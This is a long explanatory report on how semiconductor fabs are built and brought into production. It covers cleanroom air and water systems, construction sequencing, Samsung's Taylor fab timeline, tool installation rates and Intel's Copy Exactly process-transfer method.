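Cleanroom air circulates in a loop. Fans in the ceiling push it down through filters that stop at least 99.999 percent of the particles that are hardest to catch, which are about a tenth of a micrometre across. The air flows down past the tools, through a perforated floor and the holes in the waffle slab, then rises through shafts at the sides, over cooling coils, to the space above the ceiling. Chemical filters remove vapours such as ammonia, which can spoil photoresist. Fresh air replaces what the exhaust fans remove and keeps the pressure slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out rather than in.

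The international standard ISO 14644-1 ranks cleanrooms by how many particles a cubic metre of air may contain. For class N, the limit on particles of D micrometres or larger is 10^N × (0.1/D)^2.08. Each increase of one in N allows ten times as many particles.

| ISO class | Particles of 0.1 micrometres or more, per cubic metre | Particles of 0.5 micrometres or more, per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|
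| 1 | 10 | – |
| 3 | 1,000 | 35 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,520 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 35,200 |
| 9 (close to ordinary room air) | – | 35,200,000 |

If filters cover a cleanroom's whole ceiling, the room is 4 metres high and the air moves down at 0.4 metres per second, filtered air fills the room every 10 seconds, or 360 times an hour. If filters cover only a quarter of the ceiling, that falls to 90 times an hour. Even at this lower rate, a cleanroom the size of Kumamoto's would need 4,500 cubic metres of air a second, nearly the volume of two Olympic swimming pools.

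Fabs need filters in only a quarter of the ceiling because the wafers hardly ever touch the room's air. They travel in sealed plastic carriers called FOUPs, which hold 25 wafers each and ride on rails under the ceiling. A carrier docks with a tool and opens into a small enclosure that has its own filters and is much cleaner than the room, so the room itself can be ISO class 5 or 6. Without carriers, the builders would have to bring the whole floor to the enclosures' standard, which would take more fans and filters and longer testing.

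### Ultrapure water

Wafers need rinsing after many steps, and anything dissolved in the water stays on them when they dry. A fab therefore makes its own ultrapure water, typically in roughly the following stages.

| Stage | What it removes | Water afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and activated carbon | Silt, chlorine, some organic matter | Clear, but still full of salts |
| Reverse osmosis, often twice | Most salts and organic matter | Resistivity of about 0.1 to 1 megohm-centimetre |
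| Degassing and ion exchange | Carbon dioxide, oxygen, remaining salts | Close to 18 megohm-centimetres |
| Ultraviolet light | Organic molecules, which it breaks up, and bacteria | A few parts per billion of organic carbon, or less |
| Polishing with fresh resin and ultrafilters | The last ions and particles | 18.2 megohm-centimetres, under 1 part per billion of organic carbon |

Resistivity measures how poorly water conducts electricity. Dissolved salts carry current, so resistivity rises as water gets purer, up to a limit of 18.2 megohm-centimetres at 25°C, where the water's own ions carry the remaining current. Tap water is usually below 0.02. Near the limit, resistivity isn't sensitive enough to detect the remaining impurities, so engineers test for individual metals at around one part per trillion, or one gram in a million tonnes of water. They also want fewer than one particle larger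 than 50 nanometres per millilitre.

Pumps keep the water moving through a closed loop even when no tool is using it, because still water grows bacteria and draws impurities out of the pipes. In Kumamoto the water comes from underground. Sony had paid since 2003 to flood rice paddies outside the growing season so water would seep back into the ground. Asia Economy credits that arrangement with helping TSMC avoid a dispute with farmers.

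### Gases, chemicals, exhaust and power

A fab uses so much nitrogen that it usually has a plant next door to separate it from air. Oxygen, argon, hydrogen and helium also arrive in bulk, while more dangerous gases come in cylinders kept in ventilated cabinets. Silane, for example, can catch fire on contact with air, and a little arsine can kill. The gases flow through stainless steel tubes with polished inner walls. Welders flood each joint with argon to stop it oxidising, and testers then check it for leaks with helium, whose atoms slip through holes too small for other gases. Acids and solvents run in plastic pipes inside a second pipe that catches any leak.

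The fab needs separate exhaust ducts for acids, alkalis, solvents and plain heat. Acid fumes and ammonia in the same duct would form a salt that gradually blocked it. Scrubbers wash the acids and alkalis out of the air, and burners destroy many of the other gases.

A large fab can draw 100 megawatts or more, and it is as sensitive to brief dips in voltage as to long power cuts. The industry standard SEMI F47 requires tools to keep running when the voltage falls by half for a fifth of a second. Batteries or flywheels protect equipment that cannot tolerate such a dip, and generators keep the exhaust and safety systems running if the grid fails.

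### The order of the work

These systems depend on one another, which limits how much of the work crews can do at once. A typical sequence runs like this:

1. Crews prepare the ground, build the foundations and raise the frame, with the utility building going up at the same time.
2. They close the roof and walls. Until then, rain and dust rule out most of the clean work.
3. Electricians connect permanent power, because large pumps, fans and chillers cannot run for long on a temporary supply.
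4. Pipefitters finish the main lines, test them under pressure and clean them. The drains and waste treatment have to work first, since flushing produces a great deal of dirty water.
5. Crews build the cleanroom's walls, ceiling and raised floor under rules that get stricter by stages, from sweeping up, to wiping every surface, to full cleanroom suits.
6. The fans run with cheap filters to catch the builders' dust. Crews then fit the final filters and scan them for leaks.
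7. Testers check airflow, pressure, temperature, humidity and particle counts, first in the empty room and again after the tools are in.
8. Hazardous gases come last, after the exhaust, gas detectors and alarms have passed their own tests.

In Kumamoto the foundations took about six months. The Japan Times (2023) described a huge structure already dominating the landscape in March 2023, and the white outer walls were visible by September, according to Asia Economy's *TSMC's US Plant Falls Behind Due to Union Opposition*. The building was ready for tools about three months later. That would be very short for the whole fit-out, so crews must have done much of it behind and below the unfinished walls.

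### Overlapping, prefabricating and rehearsing

Overlapping the work this way probably saves more time than any new technology. For example, if a shell takes 12 months and its fit-out takes 8, doing one after the other takes 20 months. If the building is instead split into four equal zones, each zone needs 3 months for the shell and 2 for the fit-out. Crews can fit out each zone as soon as its shell is closed. The last shell closes in month 12, so the building is ready in month 14, six months sooner for the same hours of work.

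The result is close to the 13 months that Exyte gives for construction in Taiwan, though real zones are never so independent. Overlapping the work requires temporary walls to keep dust out of the finished zones. It also requires a stable design, because a late change can mean tearing out pipes in a finished zone. Experienced builders can take that risk more easily.

Prefabrication moves work off the site. McKinsey lists modular cleanrooms, utility equipment mounted on frames, precast concrete and prefabricated steel as candidates. A factory can assemble and test a set of pumps while crews are still pouring the floor it will stand on. Factory work is also safer, and its quality is easier to control. But the owner has to manage several small factories and the transport between them, and has to choose prefabrication early, because the building's openings must be large enough and its floors strong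 enough for the modules. McKinsey says prefabrication can shorten projects but doesn't estimate how much time it would save on a fab. On a crowded site, the benefit is probably greater than the hours of work moved elsewhere, because the remaining crews also have more room.

Commissioning, the testing of a plant's systems together, often reveals faults late in a project, when every week of delay is expensive. In virtual commissioning, engineers rehearse this testing by connecting the real control software to a digital twin of the plant. They can stop a simulated chiller, for instance, and watch whether the backup starts before the cleanroom warms up. If two valves work against each other, a programmer can correct the code months before crews install the valves. Engineers can use the model to find errors in design and software, but not a dirty pipe or a cracked weld, so crews still have to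 test the real equipment. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte therefore overstated the case when he said, in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, that "we can basically commission the fab without the fab being built", and he gave no measured saving in time.

### AI scheduling

McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* reports the best-known figures for AI in fab construction. On a large fab project in North America, a scheduling system found more than 90 possible improvements and allowed the team to cut the timeline by two months, or 10 percent, and the cost by 12 percent. The software takes in hundreds of constraints, such as which crane can lift what, how many electricians are available and when materials arrive. It then generates and compares many possible sequences of work, and can do so again whenever something goes wrong.

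This is McKinsey's own figure for a service it has an interest in promoting. McKinsey also lists the same two months and 12 percent as the method's "typical impacts", although the article describes only one project. It doesn't say how much a good human planner would have saved with a few extra weeks. If two months is 10 percent, the original schedule was about 20 months, so the percentage applies to construction, not the whole lead time. Two months would be about 6 percent of Kumamoto's 32 months.

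Even so, a saving of two months is believable. Crews on large sites lose a lot of time when they arrive to find the previous job unfinished, and a better schedule can prevent some of that without anyone working faster. The eight weeks that McKinsey credited to better project tracking on another fab probably came partly from reducing the same delays, so the two savings shouldn't be added together. Better scheduling also saves less time where crews already know the job, as in Taiwan.

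### Construction robots

Most construction robots on sale by 2026 do one job each. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings from a digital plan, Dusty Robotics' machine prints the layout of walls and pipes on the floor, and TyBot ties reinforcing bars where they cross on bridge decks and other large slabs. Building a fab involves all three jobs, and a great many pipes and ducts hang from its ceilings. Kajima, the contractor in Kumamoto, has used driverless dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers to build a dam in northern Japan. Dams suit these machines because the site is large and open, and the same few movements repeat for months.

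No builder appears to have published a measured saving from using robots across a whole fab. A rough calculation suggests the saving would be hard to notice. Suppose layout and drilling take 4 percent of 30 million labor hours, and robots do both in a quarter of the time. That saves 900,000 hours, which is a lot in wages but only 3 percent of the work. It shortens the schedule only if other crews were waiting for the holes. Robots can also work through the night, but that would not have been an advantage in Kumamoto, where people already did.

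Pipework is a more promising target for automation because it takes so many hours of skilled work. Machines have long made many of the high-purity welds, using a head that clamps around the tube and carries the electrode in a circle. People still cut the tube, square its ends, line it up, set up the argon and inspect the result, often in a tight space full of other pipes. A robot that could do all of that would relieve the shortage of specialists that delayed TSMC's Arizona fab, but the single-purpose machines of 2026 are far from able to do so.

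### Waits that extra workers do not remove

Some steps take time because of chemistry or physics. The durations below are industry rules of thumb, not measurements from Kumamoto, and they vary a lot between projects.

| Wait | Usual duration | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete hardening | About 7 days to reach two thirds of its strength, 28 for the standard test | Precast parts, faster cement, sensors in the concrete |
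| Concrete drying before coating | 4 weeks or more | Primers that tolerate damp |
| Pressure tests on pipes | Up to 24 hours a section | Testing many sections at once, or in a factory |
| Flushing the ultrapure water system | 2 to 6 weeks | Pre-cleaned pipe, hot water, an early start on the main loop |
| Purging gas lines | Hours to several days a line | Warm, dry nitrogen, with many lines at once |
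| Cleaning and certifying the cleanroom | 2 to 4 weeks | Certifying one zone at a time |

Concrete hardens through a reaction between cement and water, which extra workers cannot speed up. If the builders of a six-level structure waited 28 days at each level, they would spend five and a half months waiting. Instead, they build on each slab once it is strong enough for the next load, often after about a week, which cuts the total wait to about six weeks. Sensors that track the concrete's temperature help them judge when it is strong enough. The assessment for Kumamoto lists precast panels, mechanical joints for the reinforcement and moulds that stay in place after the pour as ways to save material. They also save time, since precast panels harden before they reach the site and workers don't have to remove permanent moulds.

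Flushing is harder to shorten. The first rinse removes loose dirt within hours, but traces of organic matter and metal keep seeping out of the pipe walls. The rate depends on the material and temperature, so pumping more water through helps little. Hot water speeds up the seepage, and manufacturers can clean the pipes and seal them in bags before delivery. Crews can also start flushing the main loop before the branches are finished, but each new branch adds contamination and needs another rinse. Gas lines have a similar problem with moisture, which clings to the steel and comes off slowly unless crews warm the tube.

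Adding testers speeds up only part of cleanroom certification. They can easily divide the particle counting. For a cleanroom of 45,000 square metres, the ISO standard requires samples at 1,215 points, and at five minutes each, ten testers could finish in about ten hours. The delay comes from dust that keeps working loose from ducts and surfaces, and from concrete that gives off moisture while engineers try to hold the humidity steady. If nothing added new particles, 90 air changes an hour would clear 99 percent of the floating particles from well-mixed air in about three minutes.

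Stricter cleanliness classes take longer to verify, because the standard requires each air sample to be large enough to hold 20 particles if the air is exactly at the class limit. For ISO class 5, a common particle counter draws enough air in under a minute. For class 1, where the limit is 10 particles per cubic metre, it has to draw 2,000 litres at every point, which takes about 70 minutes. With more counters, builders could test several points at once, but each reading would still take about 70 minutes unless the counters drew air faster. Sealed carriers spare the builders most of this testing, since only the small enclosures at the tools have to be nearly that clean.

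## Samsung in Taylor, Texas: installing tools in a finished building

Samsung's fab in Taylor, a small city near Austin, had a largely finished building by early 2025 but no major customer and few tools. Samsung held its ceremony for the first tools in April 2026 and plans volume production for 2027, more than four years after groundbreaking. In Kumamoto, tools began to arrive as soon as the building could take them. The gap between building and tools in Taylor makes it a better case than Arizona or Kumamoto for judging how long the tools take once a building exists, and how much of a long lead time is a company's own choice.

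### From groundbreaking to trial runs

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Samsung announces the fab and plans to open it in the second half of 2024 | Done |
| November 2022 | Construction starts | Done |
| April 2024 | Samsung moves the start of production to 2026 | Done |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Crews finish the shell | Reported |
| July 2025 | Tesla signs a $16.5 billion contract | Done |
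| 24 April 2026 | Samsung holds a ceremony for the first tools | Done |
| Mid-to-late December 2026 | Trial runs | Expected |
| 2027 | Volume production | Planned |

Samsung (2021) announced the project as a $17 billion investment. It hoped to break ground in the first half of 2022, according to Neowin, but construction did not begin until November. The Korea Times' *Samsung's Taylor plant to begin operations, with Tesla chips ready for fabrication* (2026) gives October 2024 as the original opening date. That was 23 months after construction began, nine months less than TSMC needed in Kumamoto for much simpler chips, so the fab would probably have opened late even with plenty of customers.

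The building was also late. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Delays Texas Fab Launch Amid Client Shortage* (2025) cites documents from Samsung's construction affiliate that give an original completion date of April 2024 and put progress at 91.8 percent in March 2025. A month later, DIGITIMES's *Samsung's Texas fab reportedly nears completion but delays loom* put progress at 99.6 percent. The two figures probably cover different work, since crews are unlikely to have built 8 percent of a fab in a month on a project nobody was rushing. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's Taylor, Texas fab could herald a breakthrough for the chipmaker* dates the finished shell to late 2024 or early 2025.

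In October 2024, Reuters' *Samsung delays taking deliveries of ASML chip gear* (2024) reported that Samsung had postponed deliveries of EUV scanners, which cost around $200 million each, because it had not won a major customer for the Taylor fab. It was also holding back other orders, and some suppliers had sent their staff home from the site. Samsung called the departures routine and kept to its 2026 date.

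The Tesla contract of July 2025 ended the wait, and Samsung began sending process engineers to Taylor. By April 2026, more than 3,000 engineers from Samsung and its suppliers were gathering there, according to SamMobile (2026). SemiMedia's *Samsung advances 2nm GAA push with Taylor fab targeting 2026 start* (2026) reported that local authorities had issued a temporary certificate of occupancy for parts of the building. This allowed engineers to set up tools in the finished areas before the whole building was formally complete.

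Reports conflict on whether the fab has processed any wafers since then. In September 2026, 金融界's *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026) reported that Samsung had started trial production of Tesla's AI5 chip. Two months later, Moon's *Samsung's Texas chip plant could begin trial runs in December* (2026) reported that trial operations had not begun. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) adds that crews were still installing and checking equipment, and that Samsung had not confirmed a date. Both accounts could be right if engineers ran a few early wafers through the first tools and planned to test the whole line in December. The later reports are the safer guide to the state of the whole fab.

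The date for volume production is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* gives early 2027 for full-scale production, which would mean a lead time of 50 to 52 months. Free Press Journal puts Tesla's AI6 chip in the second half of 2027. *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* (권, 2026) reports that an executive on Samsung's October earnings call also gave the second half of 2027 for a large customer's new 2-nanometre product. If regular output starts only with that product, the lead time will be 56 to 61 months.

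### How much of the delay was a choice

A lack of customers explains much of the delay, but probably not all of it. Samsung originally planned to make 4-nanometre chips in Taylor and switched to 2-nanometre when demand shifted. Samsung (2025) was still planning to ramp up 2-nanometre mass production in the last quarter of 2025, so a 2-nanometre fab in Texas could hardly have opened in 2024 even if it had had enough customers.

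If a large customer had ordered 4-nanometre chips in 2023, Samsung could have started installing tools at the start of 2025, when the shell was ready, and might have begun production a year later, in early 2026. On this estimate, the lack of customers delayed production by about a year. The delay was longer if the builders also slowed down because nobody needed the building, which seems likely but is hard to prove from outside.

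Some of the delay came after the contract. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Sets March EUV Trials at Taylor Fab* (January 2026) put full-scale production in the second half of 2026. By November the date had moved to 2027, although Samsung had a building, a customer in a hurry and thousands of engineers on the site. Installation and process work must account for most of that delay.

If production starts in early 2027, that will be 18 to 20 months after the Tesla contract. About nine of those months passed before the ceremony for the first tools, and the rest is close to the year that TSMC usually needs to start production after moving in tools.

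### From order to working tool

A tool goes through roughly the same steps whether it etches, deposits or measures.

When ordering a tool, the chipmaker fixes the model, its options and its exact place on the floor. Delivery times vary widely. In January 2026, a South Korean supplier called Device disclosed an order for cleaning tools worth about $7 million, and TrendForce reported that it had until October to deliver them, probably to Taylor. In 2021, ASML quoted two years for an EUV scanner. Samsung expected to switch on its first scanners in Taylor eight months after the Tesla contract, so it must have ordered them long before that.

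**Factory test.** The supplier assembles the tool and runs it in its own factory, often with the customer's engineers watching. A fault is cheapest to fix here because the designers and spare parts are close by.

**Shipping.** Workers take large tools apart again, clean the modules, seal them in bags and pack them in crates with sensors that record shocks. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and fills about 40 freight containers. SamMobile reports that the core equipment for Taylor weighs 20,000 tons, or an average of about ten tons per tool if the fab has 2,000.

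**Move-in.** Riggers lift the crates to an opening in the side of the fab, strip off the outer packing, wipe down the modules and bring them through an airlock. They roll the modules or float them on air cushions across a floor that other crews have already strengthened. The tool then goes onto a pedestal, where technicians level it and bolt it down.

**Hookup.** At Exyte's average of 50 connections per tool, a large fab would have 100,000, but Semiconductor Digest reported "over 50,000". Good builders do much of this work before the tool arrives, running pipes and cables to within a metre or two of where it will stand. They need accurate drawings from the supplier, because if a port is on the wrong side of the machine, they have to make new welds in a room that is already clean. Each vacuum line also has to pass through the floor to its pump in the sub-fab.

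In the acceptance test, the supplier's engineers turn on the power, check for leaks and test whether the tool meets the specification in the contract. For a deposition tool, they might measure how even the film is across a wafer, how many particles the tool adds, and how long it runs without stopping. When the tool passes, the customer signs for it and usually pays the last part of the price.

**First wafers.** The chipmaker's own engineers then load their recipes and run test wafers. A tool can meet the supplier's specification and still give the wrong result for a particular chip, because the film or trench it makes has to suit the steps before and after it. Taylor will be Samsung's first fab to cover its EUV masks, the plates that carry the pattern, with protective membranes called pellicles, according to Tom's Hardware. At this stage, its engineers therefore also have to show that the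 tools for mounting and inspecting pellicles work.

**Matching.** A fab has many copies of each tool, and a wafer may go to any of them. If line widths from one etcher have a standard deviation of 0.3 nanometres, and the averages of the different etchers also have a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42 nanometres, which is 41 percent more than for a single etcher. Engineers adjust each new tool until it agrees with a reference tool. The first of each type takes longest because engineers have not yet settled the reference. After matching, the fab releases the tool for production, where it must still pass process qualification along with all the others.

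### How long installation takes

Installing an EUV scanner takes months. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, received its first in December 2024 and exposed its first wafer on 1 April 2025, about three and a half months later. ASML's newest type, High-NA, has larger optics and takes longer to install. ASML estimated that the work would take 250 engineers six months. It shipped the first parts to Intel in December 2023, and Intel announced in April 2024 that it had assembled the machine and was starting to calibrate it.

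An ordinary etching or deposition tool usually takes two to three months from move-in to release for production. This industry rule of thumb varies with the tool and with how much pipework is already in place. Hookup takes two to four weeks of that time, and testing and matching take most of the rest.

A fab installs hundreds of tools at once, so the time for each one matters less than the rate at which crews can start new ones. If N is the number of tools, r the number that crews start each week and d the weeks that one tool takes, the whole job takes about

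N/r + d weeks.

Installing 2,000 tools would take 58 weeks if 40 were started each week and each took eight weeks. About 320 tools would be in progress at any time. If better software halved the eight weeks by speeding up the tests, installation would still take 54 weeks.

The same formula explains how a fab can process wafers long before all its tools are installed. Suppose 500 tools are enough for one complete path through the process. Crews could have them ready in 20 or 21 weeks and install the other 1,500 while engineers work on the process. The estimate is crude because one missing tool type can block the path, so companies install rare and slow tools such as scanners first.

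When chips were scarce in 2021, ASML began moving some of the final tests on its scanners from its own factory to the customer's site. Ordinarily, ASML would test the assembled machine, take it apart, ship it, put it back together and test it again, so the first round of tests partly duplicates the second. Skipping some of the first round gets the scanner to the customer earlier, probably by some weeks, and frees factory space for the next machine.

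The practice became common enough that ASML postponed about €3 billion of revenue from 2022 to 2023, because it could not record these sales until customers had accepted the machines. The risk is that a fault may not be found until the machine is in Texas or Taiwan, where repairs take longer than in the Netherlands. The practice works best for a model that ASML has already built many times. It would have helped Taylor little in 2024, when Samsung did not want its scanners yet.

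### Building shells before demand is certain

In October 2022, a month before groundbreaking in Taylor, Samsung announced a policy it called "Shell-First", under which it would build cleanrooms regardless of the state of the market and install tools when customers appeared. In 2024 the Taylor building was empty, and analysts at the bank Macquarie warned that it could become "a stranded asset", Reuters reported. Samsung had not planned to leave the building empty, but the result was close to what the policy describes.

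An empty building costs less to hold than an idle, fully equipped fab because the building is only about a quarter of the fab's cost. At an 8 percent annual cost of capital, a $5 billion building costs $400 million for each year it stands empty, while a fully equipped $20 billion fab would cost $1.6 billion a year if it sat idle. Tools also go out of date much faster than buildings. If Samsung had filled Taylor with tools for 4-nanometre chips in 2024, it would have had to replace or convert some of them for the 2-nanometre process that Tesla wanted.

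In return, a company with a spare shell can start installing tools about 20 months sooner, since that is how long passed between groundbreaking and the first tools in both Arizona and Kumamoto. This is about ten times the two months that McKinsey credits to AI scheduling, and it requires no new technology. Building the shell early moves the first part of the work to a point before anyone knows whether the fab will be needed, but the total time and work stay the same.

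An empty shell can also become outdated. Intel built one in Arizona, Fab 42, and decided in January 2014 to leave it empty. In February 2017 it said it would spend $7 billion to finish the fab in three to four years, and in October 2020 it announced that the fab was in operation. That took 44 months, longer than the shortest estimate for TSMC's entire first Arizona project. Intel was struggling with its 10-nanometre process for much of that time, so the building was probably not the main obstacle. But an old shell may also need more power, stronger floors and taller rooms for tools designed after it was built.

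Samsung at first had trouble filling the Taylor fab's capacity. When Elon Musk's companies began planning Terafab, Samsung reportedly suggested that Tesla take more of Taylor's capacity instead, according to TrendForce's *TSMC on Terafab* (2026). By September 2026, customers had booked all of the fab's capacity, according to Wang's *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins* (2026).

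Samsung promised in July to break ground on a second fab at the site by the end of 2026 (Nam, 2026) and to start production by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). EconoTimes gives 2029 for trial production. These dates imply a lead time of roughly three to four years, even on a site that already has roads, power and an experienced workforce. Samsung also says it has sites for 11 fabs in the United States (Lee, 2026). Already having a site saves the time spent finding one and perhaps getting some permits, but it doesn't shorten the 20 months of building.

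### Buying an existing fab

A company without a spare shell can buy another company's fab. Texas Instruments agreed in June 2021 to buy one in Lehi, Utah, from the memory maker Micron for $900 million, and was producing its own chips there by late 2022. The building already had a cleanroom and many usable tools, but Texas Instruments makes analogue chips, so it still had to replace equipment and bring in its own processes.

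In January 2026 Micron agreed to pay the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC $1.8 billion for a fab in Tongluo with a cleanroom of about 28,000 square metres. The price covered the building but not PSMC's tools, which shows that Micron was short of cleanroom space. Micron said it expected substantial output of memory chips from the second half of 2027. Even with the building already in place, it allowed at least 18 months to prepare the site and install tools, close to the two years that the research group Epoch AI assumes for upgrading a fab.

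Buying an existing fab helps one company open sooner, but it adds to the world's capacity only if the fab was idle or the buyer uses it better. Few suitable buildings are for sale, and hardly any were designed for EUV scanners.

### The cleanroom shortage of 2026

Memory makers, unlike Samsung's contract chip business, had more orders than they could fill and no space for new tools. They had cut back on building during the slump of 2023, and then demand from AI data centres rose sharply. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that sits beside AI processors, made the shortage worse because it needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity. In December 2025 Micron told investors that it could meet only half to two thirds of demand from several important customers, naming cleanroom space as one of the constraints.

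A chipmaker can get most memory tools within a year of ordering them, but a new cleanroom takes longer, so the building was on the critical path. (World output of EUV scanners also limits how many leading-edge fabs can fill their cleanrooms.) The companies responded by moving up their construction schedules. Samsung brought forward the opening of the first fab at its new site in Yongin, South Korea, by one to two years, to 2029, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026). Fortune reported that Samsung still expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027.

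SK hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, had a nearly ready building, its M15X fab in Cheongju. It had paused construction during the slump and restarted in April 2024. The cleanroom opened about 18 months later, in October 2025, and crews began installing tools straight away. In January 2026, an executive said the first wafers would go in that February.

| Site | Count starts | Count stops | Time |
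|---|---|---|---|
| M15X (SK hynix) | Cleanroom opens, October 2025 | First wafers go in, planned for February 2026 | 4 months |
| Lehi (Texas Instruments) | Agreement to buy, June 2021 | Production, late 2022 | About 18 months |
| Taylor (Samsung) | Tesla contract, July 2025 | Volume production, planned for early 2027 | 18-20 months |
| Tongluo (Micron) | Agreement to buy, January 2026 | Substantial output, planned for the second half of 2027 | 18-23 months |
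| Fab 42 (Intel) | Decision to finish the fab, February 2017 | In operation, October 2020 | 44 months |

M15X looks much faster than the others partly because the count stops when the first wafers go in, not when finished chips come out. A memory wafer takes several months to pass through the line, and stacking and testing the chips adds more time, so the first saleable output would have come perhaps eight to ten months after the cleanroom opened. SK hynix also knew well in advance which tools it wanted and was already running the process at other fabs. Samsung had to reach a similar point in Taylor after the Tesla contract, and Micron had to clear and adapt another company's building.

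A company with a finished cleanroom, a proven process and the right tools on order has less than a year of work left. If it still has to choose or order its tools, one and a half to two years is more realistic. Both estimates rest on very few cases, some of which are plans rather than completed projects.

### Robots for maintenance and installation

Fabs already automate most wafer transport, but people still do nearly all the work of installing and repairing the machines. By 2026 robots had begun to do a small share of the repairs.

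Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. It is an arm on a wheeled cart that a technician brings to an etching tool. The arm replaces worn parts, tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum chamber and cleans off built-up residue. Lam said that several advanced fabs were already using it and that it placed some parts more than twice as accurately as people do. It handles only certain tasks on certain Lam tools. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries has used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to inspect pumps and other support equipment.

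Samsung's use of humanoid robots is still at the planning stage. On 17 March 2026 Yongho Song, who heads the AI centre of its chip division, presented a "Humanoid Manufacturing Innovation Roadmap" at an Nvidia conference. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes a video in which a wheeled robot takes parts to a tool with a suspected fault, and a humanoid receives them and inspects the tool. Song said Samsung had already built the software that coordinates the work, which is linked to a digital twin of a fab in Pyeongtaek. The video does not show that the robots can do this in a working cleanroom, and Samsung gave no trial results or date for using them.

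Song also said that recovery after a fault takes about a third as long as before. If that held for every stoppage, a tool that is down 10 percent of the time would be down about 3.6 percent, and the fab would get about 7 percent more work from it. This modest gain would help during the ramp, when new tools break down often, but it would do little to bring forward the first wafer start.

Robots would shorten installation much only if they could do hookup, and no company appears to sell one that can. Hookup is hard to automate because each type of tool has its own arrangement of ports, the space below the floor is crowded, and a bad joint can release toxic gas. It may be easier to simplify the work first. If tool makers grouped a tool's 50 connections on a few standard plates, and factories prepared matching sets of pipes, crews would have far fewer joints to make on site. This would help human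 fitters immediately and make hookup easier to automate later.

If robots and standard fittings let crews start 80 tools a week instead of 40, and suppliers could deliver tools twice as fast, the 2,000 tools would take 33 weeks instead of 58. The first 500 would be ready only about six weeks sooner, because each one would still need eight weeks.

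## Intel's Copy Exactly: moving a working process into a new fab

After its tools pass their acceptance tests, a new fab still has to match the results of the fab where engineers developed the process. Chipmakers have often lost months on this step, even though the recipes already exist. Intel develops each process in one fab, now in Oregon, and then moves it to others. In the early 1990s it introduced a strict method for these transfers, called Copy Exactly.

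### Why a working process loses yield

*Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998), a thesis written after an internship at Intel, describes a problem that Intel's engineers called the "Intel U". Yield was high in the development fab, dropped when the process moved, and recovered only after the new fab had repeated much of the same learning. At the time, Intel let each receiving fab choose its own equipment and methods, as long as the results matched a list of electrical and physical measurements. Engineers treated the move as a chance to fix the process's weaknesses and buy newer tools.

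Even if each of those changes was sensible, the result could still be bad, because the steps affect one another. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) found that many steps rested on "art and know-how rather than science" and were hard to repeat on other equipment or in another building. Intel's engineers found that air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water could change the results. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode, which hardly anyone would have thought to match, had a catastrophic effect.

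Finding a cause also gets harder much faster than the number of differences grows. If two fabs differ in 10 ways, engineers have 10 possible single causes and 45 pairs that might be interacting. With 100 differences, they have 4,950 pairs.

### What Intel copies

The rule covers "everything which might affect the process, or how it is run", in Intel's words as quoted in WikiChip's *Copy Exactly! (CE!)*. Intel allows an exception only if an exact copy is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. The new fab therefore gets the same tool models, recipes, software versions and circuit boards, and even pipes of the same diameter with the same number of bends. Intel argues that a different pump that gives the same pressure in normal operation may not do so while starting up, or after two years of wear.

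Some differences between sites are unavoidable. European mains electricity differs from American in voltage and frequency. Chandler, Arizona, is about 300 metres higher than Intel's development fab in Oregon, so its air pressure is 3 to 4 percent lower.

Engineers check the copy at four levels:

1. The inputs to each tool, such as gas flow, temperature, pressure and electrical power.
2. The result of each step, such as the thickness, resistance and composition of a film.
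3. The result of a group of steps, which they measure on simple test structures such as capacitors and long, winding metal lines.
4. The finished chip, including its speed, power use and yield.

Each level has its own statistical test. If a film is too thin, engineers have to look for the cause among the inputs and may not just run the deposition tool longer. If the chamber were a few degrees too cold, for example, a longer run would correct the thickness, but the film might still be less dense than the original and etch faster several steps later, where nobody would connect the fault with the chamber's temperature.

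### The yield record

| Generation | Method | Yield in the receiving fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | Match the results, change other things freely | The first new fab kept up until late in the second year, then fell behind. Two existing fabs needed months of special effort to catch up |
| 0.8 micrometres | Much the same | A reliability problem delayed a new fab by three months, and equal yield took about a year |
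| 0.5 micrometres | Copy Exactly | Two new fabs matched the development fab from the start |
| 0.25 micrometres | Copy Exactly, extended to most of the fab's systems | Fabs matched from the first test wafer |

Copying also made faults easier to find. At the 0.5-micrometre generation, one new fab had a subtle problem with its metal lines. Engineers went through the short list of known differences, found two possible causes and ran an experiment on test wafers. Within a week they had traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe. They thought finding it would have taken many weeks under the old system.

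All of these results come from Intel. Gasser, who worked there, blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output at 1 micrometre and credited copying with the later improvement in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (1998). The curves Intel published show relative yields, not actual ones, and it had no fab that took the same process without copying it to compare against. Intel also called the 0.5-micrometre transfers its fastest ever without saying how many months they took. Still, the improvement was large and lasted for several generations, and the typing error shows how copying could have caused it. The best guide to the time saved is the time lost before Intel adopted copying, which was about three months before production and up to a year of poor yield after it began.

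### How Intel approves a change

Copied fabs would soon differ if each changed its process independently, so Intel's fabs make changes together. In the system that Fong observed in 1997, an engineer first took a proposal to a team with members from every fab that ran the process. A second team of reliability and integration specialists decided what evidence the proposal needed, and a control board checked the risks and the plan for introducing the change. These groups reviewed more than 75 papers a week.

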